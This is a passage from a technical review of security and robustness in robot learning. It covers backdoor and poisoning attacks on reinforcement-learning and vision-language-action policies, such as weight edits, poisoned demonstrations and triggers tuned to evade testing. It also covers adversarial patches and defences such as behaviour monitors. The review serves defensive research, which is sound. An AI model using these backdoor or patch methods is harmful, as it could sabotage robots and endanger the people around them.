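They also chose to alter the recordings with the largest temporal-difference errors, the gaps between value estimates and their training targets. A large gap causes a large update, and bootstrapping then spreads its effect to other states. They tested this choice on conservative Q-learning (CQL), a pessimistic algorithm, with 5% of the recordings poisoned and the trigger appearing every ten steps. On Walker2d, the agent scored 2,972 with random recordings poisoned and 452 with the largest-error recordings poisoned. On Hopper, the scores were 1,031 and 33. The choice mattered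 much less on HalfCheetah, where the scores were 3,310 and 2,873.

Too much poisoning can expose the attack. Doubling the poisoned share to 10% cut the Hopper policy's score when no trigger was present from 1,941 to 937, which would probably alert anyone who tested the policy.

### Tampering with software and finished policies

Robot developers often download software components and trained policies. Vyas, Caron and colleagues (2025) tested attacks on both in *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*. One attack, TrojanentRL, puts a backdoor in the rollout buffer, the component that stores recent experience for training. Retraining the policy from scratch with the same buffer does not remove the backdoor, because the buffer poisons the new training data too.

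The InfrectroRL attack changes the weights of a trained policy and requires no training data. It modifies one neuron in each layer so that these neurons respond to the trigger and pass a signal to the target action. In tests on six Atari games, the modified policy took the target action at least 99% of the time when the trigger was present, and kept between 85% and 100% of its normal performance when it was absent. TrojanentRL was less consistent, with success rates from 23% on Space Invaders to 100% on Beam Rider.

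InfrectroRL edits the weights of a neural network. Attackers can do this to any neural network, not only one trained with reinforcement learning, so changing the learning algorithm would not prevent the attack.

### Are some learning algorithms more exposed?

A fair comparison of algorithms gives the attacker the same access to each one. Rathbun and colleagues came closest to this by using the Daze attack against TD3 and DQN as well as PPO. TD3 was slightly more vulnerable than PPO on all three simulated robots, while DQN was less vulnerable than PPO on both games.

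| Task | Share of steps with trigger | PPO | TD3 | DQN |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HalfCheetah | 1% | 92.4% | 99.5% | – |
| Hopper | 1% | 94.1% | 99.9% | – |
| Reacher | 1% | 98.5% | 100% | – |
| Q*bert | 0.3% | 99.3% | – | 96.5% |
| Breakout | 0.3% | 97.6% | – | 74.1% |

Rathbun and colleagues suggest that bootstrapping makes TD3 easier to attack. TD3 learns that states with random movement have low values and uses those values directly to lower its estimates for actions that lead to them. PPO relies more on sampled returns, which vary more. But DQN also bootstraps, so this explanation should apply to it too.

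Another possible explanation is how well each algorithm learned the task. A skilled policy loses more reward when it acts randomly, so Daze's punishment should affect it more. In all five comparisons, the algorithm with the higher normal score under Daze was more vulnerable to the attack. On HalfCheetah, for example, TD3 scored 14,660 and PPO scored 1,628. The experiments don't separate this effect from that of bootstrapping.

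The on-policy methods PPO and TRPO also show no consistent difference in vulnerability. On the TurtleBot3, three of the four attacks worked better against PPO, but TrojDRL worked better against TRPO.

Zhao and colleagues tested the same attack on the offline algorithms CQL, BCQ and implicit Q-learning (IQL), the last of which avoids estimating the values of actions missing from the data. The table shows what share of its normal score each poisoned policy kept, first with the trigger appearing every 10 steps and then every 20 steps.

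| Robot | CQL | IQL | BCQ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Walker2d | 13% / 92% | 10% / 61% | 18% / 53% |
| HalfCheetah | 61% / 78% | 51% / 61% | 71% / 83% |
| Hopper | 2% / 71% | 3% / 89% | 52% / 74% |

BCQ was the most robust on all three robots when the trigger appeared every 10 steps, perhaps because it stays close to the recorded actions. When the trigger appeared every 20 steps, BCQ was the most robust only on HalfCheetah.

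None of these experiments compares online and offline methods when attackers have equal access. Daze cannot attack a fixed set of recordings because it has to respond to what the policy does. Offline attackers change recorded rewards and actions, which a malicious simulator may be unable to change. The evidence doesn't support choosing a learning algorithm for its resistance to backdoors, and the attacker's type of access seems to matter more than the algorithm.

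### Monitoring behaviour and looking for triggers

Some defences watch for unusual actions while the robot is running. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, first record how often a policy assigns each probability to each action in clean runs. They then calculate a drift score at every step:

½ · Σₖ ((pₖ − μₖ) / σₖ)²

Here pₖ is the current probability of action k, and μₖ and σₖ are its usual mean and standard deviation. If an action's probability is normally 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.05, a jump to 0.30 adds 8 to the score. After five high scores in a row, BehaviorGuard replaces the policy's action half the time with the action most common at that point in clean runs.

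BehaviorGuard restored most of the lost performance. On the game Seaquest, a TrojDRL trigger reduced the score from 1,663 to 141, and BehaviorGuard raised it to 1,656. In three simulated contests between two robots, where an opponent's movements served as the trigger, the detector found 88% to 92% of triggered episodes and wrongly flagged 1% of clean ones. It also worked against an attack that weakened two older defences by keeping false rewards small.

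The replacement action depends on the time, not on what the robot currently observes. This may be good enough in games that unfold much the same way each time, but a robot that reaches a doorway two seconds late could receive an action meant for the other side of it. Yu and colleagues did not test BehaviorGuard on physical robots, Daze or edited weights. They leave for future work the problem of attackers who deliberately keep the drift score low.

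*PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) uses a statistical model whose uncertainty rises when an observation and action differ from those in clean runs. Across seven games, a triggered step received a higher uncertainty score than a normal one about 86% of the time. The detector would therefore make many mistakes on a robot that makes several decisions a second. It also needs a clean environment in which to record normal behaviour, which someone with only a poisoned simulator does not have. Trigger-free runs on the real robot might provide this data, but they would take time and might carry some risk.

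Other defences look for the trigger. BIRD and SHINE try to reconstruct it and then retrain the policy to ignore it. Both worked well against TrojDRL in Vyas and colleagues' tests. After treatment with SHINE, a policy with a TrojDRL backdoor scored 20.9 on Pong, almost the maximum, but one with an InfrectroRL backdoor still scored −20.4. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) searches for triggers made up of a series of actions by simulating many possible sequences.

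### Controlling simulators and data

Engineers can also make poisoning harder by controlling what goes into training. Rathbun and colleagues recommend simulators whose code the user can inspect, although they warn that inspection can miss an attack. Checking the rewards would not reveal Daze, because the rewards are correct. Its triggers and random actions can look like ordinary domain randomisation. Replaying some of the recorded actions in a trusted second simulator might reveal the substituted actions, but Rathbun and colleagues did not test this.

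Vyas and colleagues recommend verifying the source of downloaded software and policies and checking whether anyone has changed them. Retraining with a rollout buffer from a trusted source would remove TrojanentRL. Comparing a policy file with the developer's original would reveal InfrectroRL's changes if the original was clean.

Recorded data is harder to check, because a harmful recording can look safe. *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines* (2026) considers a supplier whose recordings would produce a safe policy if engineers trained on them directly. The recordings cause harm only when engineers use them to train a world model and then train a policy on the data that this model generates. Attackers can also plant backdoors in policies that imitate demonstrations and in neural path planners, and *TrojanWorld* (2026) describes a backdoor for robots that plan with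 a world model.

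## Policies trained to imitate demonstrations

Imitation policies avoid reward exploitation and inaccurate value estimates, but they learn only from situations that their demonstrators encountered. A mistake such as tilting a cup can take the robot outside those situations and so lead to further mistakes, a process called compounding error.

### From one mistake to many

Suppose a cloned policy makes a mistake on a fraction ε of steps in situations like those in the demonstrations, and a task takes T steps. (Here ε is an error rate, not a perturbation budget.) In the worst case the robot never recovers from its first mistake. The chance that this mistake comes at any particular step is at most ε, and it spoils at most T steps. Adding up the T possible steps gives

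expected number of bad steps ≤ ε·T²

Ross and Bagnell published a bound of this form in 2010, and *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) recovers it as the classic result for learners that cannot consult the demonstrator.

With an error rate of 1% and 100 steps, the bound is 0.01 × 100² = 100. That is every step of the task, so the bound rules nothing out. For a robot that never recovers, the exact figure is

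Σ (1 − 0.99ᵗ) for t = 1 to 100, which is about 37

A robot that recovers from a mistake immediately has only one bad step on average, so the same policy can do well or badly depending on how easily the task allows recovery. Doubling the length of the task quadruples the bound on the policy's error. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) describes this quadratic growth as unavoidable in the worst case, even if the learner can ask the demonstrator questions.

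Errors can grow even faster when actions are continuous, because every action is then slightly wrong. If each step enlarges a deviation by 5%, an error of 1 mm becomes 13 cm after 100 steps. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) builds on a proof that such exponential growth can happen even when the demonstrator reliably corrects errors and the robot's own dynamics are stable. The growth occurs because the learned policy reacts wrongly to deviations. A policy trained only on the correct path may respond to a drift to the left by steering further left, where a demonstrator would steer right.

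### What action chunks change

Most recent imitation policies predict a chunk of several actions from one observation and carry out some or all of them before taking another observation, which leaves fewer chances to react wrongly. Suppose each new prediction can multiply a deviation by up to five, while the arm's position controller removes 10% of the remaining deviation at every step. After a 16-step chunk, the deviation is at most 5 × 0.9¹⁶ = 0.93 times its original size, so it shrinks from one chunk to the next.

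Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this argument. If the robot's dynamics shrink deviations without help from the policy, carrying out actions in long enough chunks keeps the total error within a constant multiple of the error on the demonstrations, however long the task is. This guarantee does not extend to predicting many actions and using only the first.

Deviations rarely shrink reliably in practice, according to *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (Goyal, 2026). Goyal slightly changed one action in many states of 12 simulated manipulation tasks, then measured whether the resulting deviation grew or shrank over the next 8 to 24 steps. In most states, the measurement was too small or too uncertain to classify. In the others, deviations grew more often than they shrank, and choosing a new action at every step rarely turned growth into clear shrinkage.

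Chunks nevertheless improve success rates greatly, so they probably help in other ways too. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) compares them with delayed policies, which choose a new action at every step but base it on an observation from several steps earlier. An older observation helps because less error had built up when the camera recorded it. If actions are target positions, the worst-case loss grows roughly as ε·T² for an ordinary policy and ε·T²/k for chunks or delays of k steps.

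The table gives success rates in simulation. The last column shows a policy trained on chunks that picks a random delay at every step.

| Tasks | Single actions | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delays |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Libero-90 (90 tasks) | 68.9% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 93.6% |
| Libero-10 (10 tasks) | 19.8% | 88.7% | 86.8% | 88.5% |
| Square | 69.0% | 85.4% | 80.8% | 82.4% |
| Tool Hang | 28.0% | 75.2% | 51.6% | 71.8% |

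A fixed delay was enough on the Libero tasks but not on Tool Hang, where the robot assembles a small stand and hangs a tool on it. Random delays closed most of the gap on Tool Hang. Lazzati and colleagues conclude that a chunked policy works partly like an ensemble, because it learns to predict the same action from many earlier observations.

Some of the single-action policy's failures come from the demonstrations. In a drawer-opening task, the demonstrators paused at the handle for several steps before pulling. The image barely changes during the pause, so a policy whose only input is the current image has no information about how long the robot has waited. Using a chunk of actions or a delay can reproduce the pause.

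### What corrective data changes

Demonstrations of recovery can supply the missing situations. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes DAgger (data aggregation) as a standard remedy. Engineers run the learned policy, ask the demonstrator for the correct action in each state it reached, add the answers to the data and train the policy again. This takes repeated work from the demonstrator.

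Zhang and colleagues show that one round of data collection can be enough. While the demonstrator controls the robot, software adds small random errors to the movements but records the actions the demonstrator intended, so the recordings include recoveries from small deviations. Some recordings should be made without this noise, since it also moves the robot away from the path it should learn. If the robot's dynamics are unstable, some change to the data is essential, because no learning algorithm can rule out errors that grow exponentially when it learns from ordinary demonstrations alone.

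*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) proves that when the recorded actions are noisy, any method that learns only from fixed recordings can have an error that grows exponentially with the length of the task.

### Five ways to choose an action

Compounding error happens without an attacker, but an attacker can also cause the first mistakes by altering the camera images. Kalra and colleagues tested this on five algorithms. They looked for a single perturbation δ to add to every image, choosing it to maximise

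E[L(π(s + δ), a)], with every value of δ between −16/256 and 16/256

where s is a demonstrated image, a is the demonstrated action and L is the algorithm's own training error. Imitation policies have no critic to show which actions are harmful, so the attack simply moves the policy away from the demonstrations.

| Algorithm | How it chooses an action | What the attack increases |
|---|---|---|
| Plain behaviour cloning | A network outputs one action | Distance from the demonstrated action |
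| LSTM-GMM | A network with memory outputs a mixture of normal distributions over actions | Improbability of the demonstrated action |
| Implicit behaviour cloning (IBC) | A network gives each of many candidate actions an "energy", and the robot takes the lowest | Energy of the demonstrated action compared with others |
| Diffusion Policy | A network turns random numbers into a sequence of actions by removing noise in many steps | Error in the network's estimate of the noise |
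| VQ-BeT | A transformer picks codes that stand for short action sequences, then a second output adjusts them | Errors in the codes and the adjustment |

All five policies first pass the altered image through an image encoder, but the encoder's output affects each one differently. In plain cloning, it shifts the action directly. In LSTM-GMM, it also enters the memory, so it can influence later actions. IBC scores all candidate actions against the same altered image, so the robot's action changes only if a different candidate has the lowest energy. Diffusion Policy uses the altered image at every denoising step. In VQ-BeT, a small change may leave the code unchanged or switch the robot to a different action sequence.

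Even without an attack, rounding actions to a limited set of codes can add an error proportional to the length of the task, as *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) shows. More demonstrations do not remove this error. VQ-BeT's adjustment is meant to reduce the rounding error.

### The five-algorithm comparison

The tests used three simulated tasks: lifting a cube (Lift), moving a drinks can to another bin (Can) and fitting a square nut over a rod (Square). Each entry gives the success rate without and then with the attack, over 150 runs. The attacker had the policy's parameters and altered both camera views but not the joint readings.

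| Algorithm | Lift | Can | Square |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain behaviour cloning | 0.97 / 0.07 | 0.76 / 0.00 | 0.50 / 0.00 |
| LSTM-GMM | 0.95 / 0.00 | 0.90 / 0.05 | 0.51 / 0.00 |
| IBC | 0.76 / 0.69 | 0.02 / 0.01 | 0.00 / 0.01 |
| Diffusion Policy | 1.00 / 0.47 | 0.97 / 0.00 | 0.96 / 0.01 |
| VQ-BeT | 1.00 / 0.41 | 0.97 / 0.01 | 0.59 / 0.02 |

Every algorithm ends up near zero on Can and Square. Lift tolerates larger errors because the gripper only has to close somewhere around the cube and rise. Kalra and colleagues conclude that the methods they call implicit, IBC and Diffusion Policy, are more robust than those that output an action explicitly.

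The evidence for this is mostly IBC's result on Lift, where it kept 91% of its success rate while plain cloning kept 7%, a gap too large to attribute to chance. The other two tasks provide no useful evidence because IBC could barely do them before the attack. Diffusion Policy scored only 0.06 higher on Lift than VQ-BeT, an explicit method. Both scores varied by about 0.35 between the three random seeds, so the standard error of that difference is roughly 0.28. On the harder tasks, Diffusion Policy lost almost all of its success rate.

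Kalra and colleagues suggest that IBC benefits from randomness in how it selects actions, and from training that compares each demonstrated action with many alternatives. Randomness alone can't be the explanation, because Diffusion Policy also starts from random numbers. Kalra and colleagues suspect that a fixed perturbation pushes all of Diffusion Policy's denoising steps in a consistent direction. The experiment also does not rule out another explanation, that the IBC policy for Lift relied less on the images.

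### Perturbations that work on other policies

On the Can and Square tasks, perturbations computed on one algorithm's policy often lower the success rate of another's, particularly perturbations computed on Diffusion Policy. The table compares success rates under the Diffusion Policy perturbations and under random noise of the same size. When the target was also a Diffusion Policy, it came from a different training run than the policy used to compute the perturbations.

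| Target | Can, random noise | Can, transferred | Square, random noise | Square, transferred |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain behaviour cloning | 0.72 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| LSTM-GMM | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.41 | 0.00 |
| Diffusion Policy | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.12 |
| VQ-BeT | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.22 |

Perturbations transfer much less well from the other four algorithms to Diffusion Policy. They left it with a success rate of 0.87 to 0.93 on Square, although one computed on plain behavior cloning cut its success rate to 0.31 on Can. The shared type of image encoder does not obviously explain this asymmetry on its own.

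On Lift, perturbations computed on policies trained with other algorithms had almost no effect, except on LSTM-GMM, which random noise alone reduced to 0.41. A perturbation computed on one plain cloning policy reduced another only to 0.77, compared with 0.07 when the attacker had the target's own parameters. Much of the weakness on Lift is therefore specific to individual trained networks rather than to the algorithm.

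### Attacking a chain of denoising steps

Diffusion Policy is awkward to attack because each action depends on a long chain of network calls that starts from random numbers. The direct attack changes the image to move the final action as far as possible from the original, which requires computing gradients back through the whole chain. *Diffusion Policy Attacker* (Chen, Xue and Chen, 2024) reports that on the Lift task, each such attack took about 70 seconds and the policy still succeeded every time.

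Their own method, DP-Attacker, needs only one link of the chain at a time. It takes a good action sequence τ, adds known noise n for a randomly chosen denoising step k, and changes the image I to maximise the network's error in estimating that noise:

E[‖n̂(τ + n, k, I + δ) − n‖²]

Here n̂ is the network's estimate. On Lift this took 1.8 seconds and reduced the success rate to 0.62. A version that steered the policy towards a particular bad action took 1.3 seconds and reduced the success rate to 0.02.

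An attacker can also compute a single perturbation in advance, so that no calculation is needed while the robot moves. Such perturbations, limited to 3% of the pixel range, cut the success rate from 0.92 to 0.10 on Can and from 0.92 to 0.04 on Square, but only from 1.00 to 0.80 on Lift. Random noise of similar size had little effect on most tasks.

Chen and colleagues also placed a patterned patch on the simulated table. On the Can task, it reduced one policy's success rate from 0.98 to 0.16, while a patch of random noise reduced the rate only to 0.90. On the Tool Hang task, a random patch alone reduced another policy's success rate from 0.86 to 0.12, so most of the damage on that task came from having an unfamiliar object in view.

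The image encoder seems to be the weak point. Successful attacks changed its output far more than random noise did, and the denoising network then received a misleading description of the scene. Other imitation policies use similar encoders, so this weakness is not specific to diffusion policies.

### A patch that derails the first step

Vision-language-action (VLA) models are large policies that take camera images and a written instruction. Some, such as OpenVLA, output each action as a series of tokens, much as a language model writes words. An attack on such a model can try to raise the probability of a wrong token. Others, such as π0 and π0.5, use flow matching, a relative of diffusion. They start with a random action sequence A and move it towards a sensible one in ten small steps:

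A ← A + (1/10)·v(A, o)

where o is the observation and the network v gives the direction. There is no token to flip, and an attack on the final action has to work back through all ten steps.

Tae and Lee (2026) argue in *DRIFT* that this is why flow-matching models had looked robust. They place a small square patch over the gripper in the wrist camera's image and optimise it to change v as much as possible at the first step only. They compare it with UADA, which targets the final action, and EDPA, which targets the image encoder's output. The table gives the percentage fall in success caused by each patch, averaged over four sets of simulated tasks. On π0, the EDPA patch had four times the area of the others because it did not work at the smaller size.

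| Patch | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Random | 3.7% | 6.5% |
| UADA | 13.2% | 30.5% |
| EDPA | 25.3% | 1.5% |
| DRIFT | 99.8% | 99.3% |

With the DRIFT patch, π0 typically closed its gripper within the first few control steps, long before it reached the object, and then moved around with the gripper shut.

An early error matters because every later step starts from its result. Patches aimed at any one of the first six steps made nearly all tasks fail, while patches aimed at one of the last four had almost no effect. Targeting more steps at once weakened the patch. On π0, targeting the first three steps together lowered the attack's success rate to 77.5%. The changes that disturb early and late steps partly conflict, so their gradients cancel when added. This may also explain UADA's poor results, since Tae and Lee's version computes gradients through all ten steps.

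The attack almost always failed when each pixel in the patch could change by at most 0.05, but it succeeded 97% of the time when the limit was 0.1, so a tester who stopped at 0.05 would have concluded that the model was robust.

The attacker needs the target model's parameters, since a patch computed on π0 reduced π0.5's success by only 8.9%. Moderate JPEG compression of the camera image blocked most attacks on three of the four task sets, but an attacker who allowed for the compression regained some of the effect. All the experiments were in simulation, with the patch pasted into the image.

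They also don't show that flow matching is more fragile than using tokens, because they include no token-based model. *RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) offers a closer comparison between π0 and π0-FAST, which has the same vision-language network but outputs tokens. Under 17 kinds of ordinary disturbance, π0 did better by 5.1 percentage points. Flow matching may therefore help a little against ordinary disturbances but still be vulnerable to a patch designed to attack it.

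### Poisoned demonstrations

Behaviour cloning is easy to poison in principle because it copies whatever actions accompany an observation. With a squared-error objective, the best prediction for an observation is the average of the actions recorded with it. Suppose 5 of 200 demonstrations show an upside-down cup, and all five pair it with the same bad action. If the network can recognise the upside-down cup, its best prediction is that bad action, even though only 2.5% of the demonstrations are poisoned. An attacker does not have to falsify any rewards, and the other 195 demonstrations preserve the policy's normal behaviour.

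An, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *FlowHijack*, planted such a backdoor in π0 by training it further on poisoned examples. They added one training objective that redirects the early part of the flow-matching process when the trigger is present, and another that keeps the resulting bad movements at a normal speed. On one set of simulated tasks, with an upside-down cup as the trigger, the altered model succeeded 97.8% of the time when the trigger was absent, slightly more often than the original model, and failed every time when it was in view. An upright cup had little effect.

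On three other sets of tasks, with the same kind of trigger, the altered model failed 64% to 91% of the time. These figures include tasks it would have failed anyway, about one in six on the hardest set.

For comparison, An and colleagues adapted BadVLA, a backdoor attack designed for token-based models. It caused failure at least 95% of the time on all four sets when the trigger was a conspicuous white square, but only 11% to 69% of the time with the subtler object triggers. Attacks built for token-based models can therefore carry over to flow matching, but less reliably.

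Further training on clean demonstrations only partly removed FlowHijack's backdoor. After 10,000 steps, one version still failed 67.7% of the time when the trigger was present. The attackers controlled the training objective as well as the data. Someone who publishes an altered model could realistically do this, but someone who only contributes demonstrations could not.

### Training for disturbances

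RobustVLA, Guo and colleagues' defence, trains a VLA model on disturbances to both its inputs and its actions. For actions, it finds the small change to a demonstrated sequence that increases the training error most, then trains on both the changed sequence and the original. For inputs, it trains the model to choose the same actions when noise, lighting or wording changes but the task does not. It concentrates on whichever disturbance currently increases the error most, but occasionally tries the others.

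The table shows success rates on simulated tasks for π0, for π0 trained with randomly chosen input disturbances, and for RobustVLA.

| Disturbance | π0 | Random disturbances | RobustVLA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 96.0% | 94.8% | 95.5% |
| Dead pixels | 20.8% | 54.5% | 93.8% |
| Changed words in the instruction | 78.7% | 78.8% | 91.3% |
| Constant error in the actions | 23.0% | 27.6% | 42.3% |
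| Random noise in the actions | 31.4% | 30.1% | 36.0% |
| External force | 37.1% | 31.9% | 40.8% |
| Average of all 17 | 62.6% | 61.8% | 76.6% |

RobustVLA gained an average of 14 points with almost no loss in normal performance. It improved much less against disturbances to the robot's movements than against disturbances to its inputs. Guo and colleagues attribute the policy's vulnerability to movement disturbances to compounding error, since a wrong movement takes the robot somewhere its demonstrations do not cover, while a false image does so only if the policy responds to it.

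In tests of one task on a real arm under several kinds of disturbance, π0 succeeded 37.5% of the time and RobustVLA 92.5% with 25 demonstrations. With 100 demonstrations, π0 reached 65.0% and RobustVLA 95.0%, so more ordinary demonstrations helped π0 but did not make up for its lack of training on disturbances. The 17 simulated disturbances did not include an optimised patch like DRIFT's, so it is unknown how well RobustVLA resists that kind of attack.

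## Planning with a learned world model

Unlike an imitation policy, a planner with a world model can pursue goals that nobody demonstrated. But the world model also learns from recorded data, and when the planner searches for the movements with the best predicted result, it tends to find ones for which the prediction is too optimistic.

### How the cross-entropy method searches

Most of the planners tested so far use latent world models, which predict a compressed description of the camera image (the latent state) instead of the image itself. DINO-WM, for example, compresses images with a fixed vision network, DINOv2, and trains a second network to predict how the latent state changes. The goal is usually a picture, which the planner compresses in the same way. The planner rates each action sequence by the distance between the last predicted latent state and the goal's latent state, and a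 smaller distance is better.

The cross-entropy method (CEM) searches for a cheap sequence. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, used these settings:

1. Draw 300 sequences of 25 actions from a normal distribution.
2. Predict the outcome of each sequence with the world model and compute its cost.
3. Keep the 30 cheapest sequences.
4. Refit the distribution's means and standard deviations to those 30.
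5. Repeat until the search has run 30 times, then return the final means as the plan.

Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) averages all the sequences instead of applying a cut-off, weighting a sequence with predicted cost c in proportion to e^(−c/λ). The few lowest-cost sequences dominate the average when λ is small, and the weight spreads more evenly as λ grows.

### Why the cheapest plan can be wrong

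Suppose a planner compares six sequences:

| Sequence | True cost | Model's error | Predicted cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 4 | +1 | 5 |
| B | 5 | −1 | 4 |
| C | 6 | +1 | 7 |
| D | 7 | −5 | 2 |
| E | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| F | 9 | +4 | 13 |

The errors add up to zero, so the model's predictions are right on average. If CEM keeps the two sequences with the lowest predicted costs, it keeps D and B, whose costs the model underestimates by an average of 3. With λ = 2, MPPI gives D 58% of the total weight. Choosing the lowest predicted cost favours sequences whose cost the model underestimates, much as taking the maximum in Q-learning favours actions whose value is overestimated.

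The first round of selection still helps a little, because D and B have an average true cost of 6, compared with 6.5 for all six. Later rounds compare sequences whose true costs are more alike, so the model's errors account for more of the differences in predicted cost. If D's predicted cost is low because the model is wrong about large movements, the next 300 sequences will contain more large movements. *Deep Reinforcement Learning: From First Principles to Reasoning Models*, a general introduction, warns that a slightly wrong model can become dangerously wrong when something optimises against it.

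A world model can therefore test well on average and still mislead a planner. *Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models* (2026) similarly argues that a model can do well on a test of how it ranks all the candidates and still mislead CEM, which uses only the candidates the model ranks best.

### Plans that get worse with more search

To measure this effect, Tian and colleagues ran the search once for each problem and executed the current plan in a simulator after every iteration, always from the same start. They call a plan adversarial if the world model predicts that it will reach the goal but it fails when executed. The adversarial rate is the share of problems where the final plan fails, counting only problems that were solved by the plan from at least one iteration.

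DINO-WM gave the clearest example on Wall, a task of moving between two rooms through a door. Over 148 problems, the success rate of the cross-entropy method (CEM) peaked at 0.56 after 11 iterations and fell to 0.39 after 30, while the predicted cost kept falling. In a separate test with 60 iterations, the success rate ended at 0.28. Over the 30 iterations, CEM found a working plan for 122 problems but ended with a failing plan for 64 of them, an adversarial rate of 52%. In all 61 cases where the two plans could be compared, the failing plan had the lower predicted cost.

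The researchers repeated the test on 13 combinations of model, task and planner, some of which used two other models, LeWorldModel (LeWM) and JEPA-WM. In Cube, a robot arm moves a cube. In Push-T, the robot pushes a T-shaped block into place, and in Reacher, a two-jointed arm reaches for a target. TwoRoom and PointMaze are navigation tasks. The last two columns give the final plan's success rate without replanning, first for the planner alone and then with a repair called the round-trip check.

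| Model and task | Planner | Adversarial rate | Success, alone | Success, with check |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DINO-WM, Wall | MPPI | 68% | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| DINO-WM, Wall | CEM | 52% | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| LeWM, Reacher | CEM | 47% | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | MPPI | 32% | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| LeWM, Cube | MPPI | 17% | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| LeWM, Cube | CEM | 16% | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | CEM | 14% | 0.71 | 0.75 |
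| LeWM, Push-T | CEM | 8% | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| LeWM, TwoRoom | CEM | 7% | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| LeWM, TwoRoom | MPPI | 7% | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| JEPA-WM, Push-T | CEM | 6% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| DINO-WM, PointMaze | CEM | 0% | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| DINO-WM, Push-T | CEM | 0% | 0.92 | 0.88 |

Seven combinations lost 14% to 68% of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost at most 8%. Both planners and all three models appear among the seven, so neither CEM's cut-off nor one bad model explains the losses. The task seems to matter a lot, since the seven include all four results on Wall and none of the three on Push-T.

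The adversarial rate can overstate the harm from a longer search because a problem counts as solved if any one of the 30 plans succeeds, and a borderline plan may succeed once by luck. On Cube, CEM's adversarial rate was 16%, but its success rate fell only from a peak of 0.68 to 0.64 at the end of the search.

On Wall, much of the problem comes from the training data. In the recorded images, the agent moves two units for each unit of action, but in the stored positions it moves only one. DINO-WM learned from both and predicts only half the change in position that an action causes. CEM exploited this error by choosing actions that were too large. When Tian and colleagues trained the model further on corrected positions, success rose to 0.82 and the adversarial rate fell to 5%. On 50 problems, the same training gave a success rate of 0.84 with corrected positions but only 0.42 with the original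 ones, so the extra training alone does not explain the improvement. The paper reports no similar labelling error for Reacher or Cube.

### Why clipping and novelty scores do little

The failing plans on Wall often contain very large actions, so one remedy is to clip every action to the range in the training data. Clipping raised CEM's success rate on Wall from 0.39 to 0.52 and lowered its adversarial rate to 37%. On Cube, only 3% of the actions were out of range before clipping, and the adversarial rate stayed at 16%. The failing plans there combine ordinary actions into sequences whose outcomes the model predicts wrongly. Clipping also reduced success from 0.64 to 0.61 on Cube and from 0.77 to 0.70 on TwoRoom.

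Novelty scores measure how much a prediction differs from the training data. Tian and colleagues tested how often these scores rank a failing plan as more suspicious than a working one, where guessing would give 0.5. The distance from the last predicted state to the nearest training example scored 0.47 on Wall and 0.46 on Cube. The best of the other novelty scores reached 0.56 on Wall and 0.63 on Cube.

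These scores perform poorly because the search moves the predicted ending as close as it can to the goal image. The goal image resembles the training data, so the predicted ending looks normal whether or not the plan works. Checking the planned actions for unusual values was slightly better on Wall, at 0.63, but reached only 0.56 on Cube.

### Reading actions back from the prediction

The round-trip check compares the planned actions with the predicted states. Tian and colleagues trained a small network to estimate, from two consecutive latent states, the action that led from one to the other. If the plan contains a large movement but the predicted states imply a small one, the check raises the plan's cost:

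c̃ = ĉ + β · (σ(ĉ)/σ(r)) · r

Here ĉ is the predicted cost and r is the average squared difference between the planned actions and those implied by the predicted states. The standard deviations σ, calculated over the current candidates, put the two quantities on the same scale, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

The world models in these tests predict one state for every five actions, so the states do not determine the individual actions. For example, moving 2 cm and then standing still ends in the same place as moving 1 cm twice. The check therefore compares only the sum of each group of five actions. On TwoRoom, a network predicted these sums almost perfectly, while a network predicting the individual actions did no better than always guessing their average.

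An earlier method, ACID, compares individual actions. *FoLaSim* (2026) reports that ACID's mismatch provably bounds the part of the prediction error that the actions can explain, if the latent dynamics are linear and the network that infers the actions is ideal. Tian and colleagues achieved a success rate of 0.64 on Wall with individual actions as the target and 0.76 with sums.

The check reduced CEM's adversarial rate on Wall from 52% to 10% and added at most 3.1% to planning time in tests on Wall and Cube. It also made the predicted costs more useful late in the search. With the check, 80% of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates at iteration 20 carried over to their true costs, compared with 44% with CEM alone.

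With replanning, the check raised success on Cube from 0.70 to 0.81. On Wall, it raised success only from 0.88 to 0.89, because the standard procedure there stops each search after 10 iterations, before the plans get worse, and then replans.

Planners can still exploit the world model with the check in place, and success on Wall fell to 0.65 when the search ran for 60 iterations. The check also lowered success in five of the six combinations with low adversarial rates, although some of these drops were only a few problems. Engineers should therefore measure a planner's adversarial rate before adding the check.

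### When the search or the goal is at fault

A planner can also fail because it never tries a good plan. Yin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation*, found that standard CEM explores poorly when a model reads five actions at once. CEM draws the five actions independently, so they partly cancel. If each has a standard deviation of 1, their average has a standard deviation of 1/√5, or about 0.45, compared with 0.89 in the Push-T training data. CEM therefore seldom tries the sustained movements common in that data.

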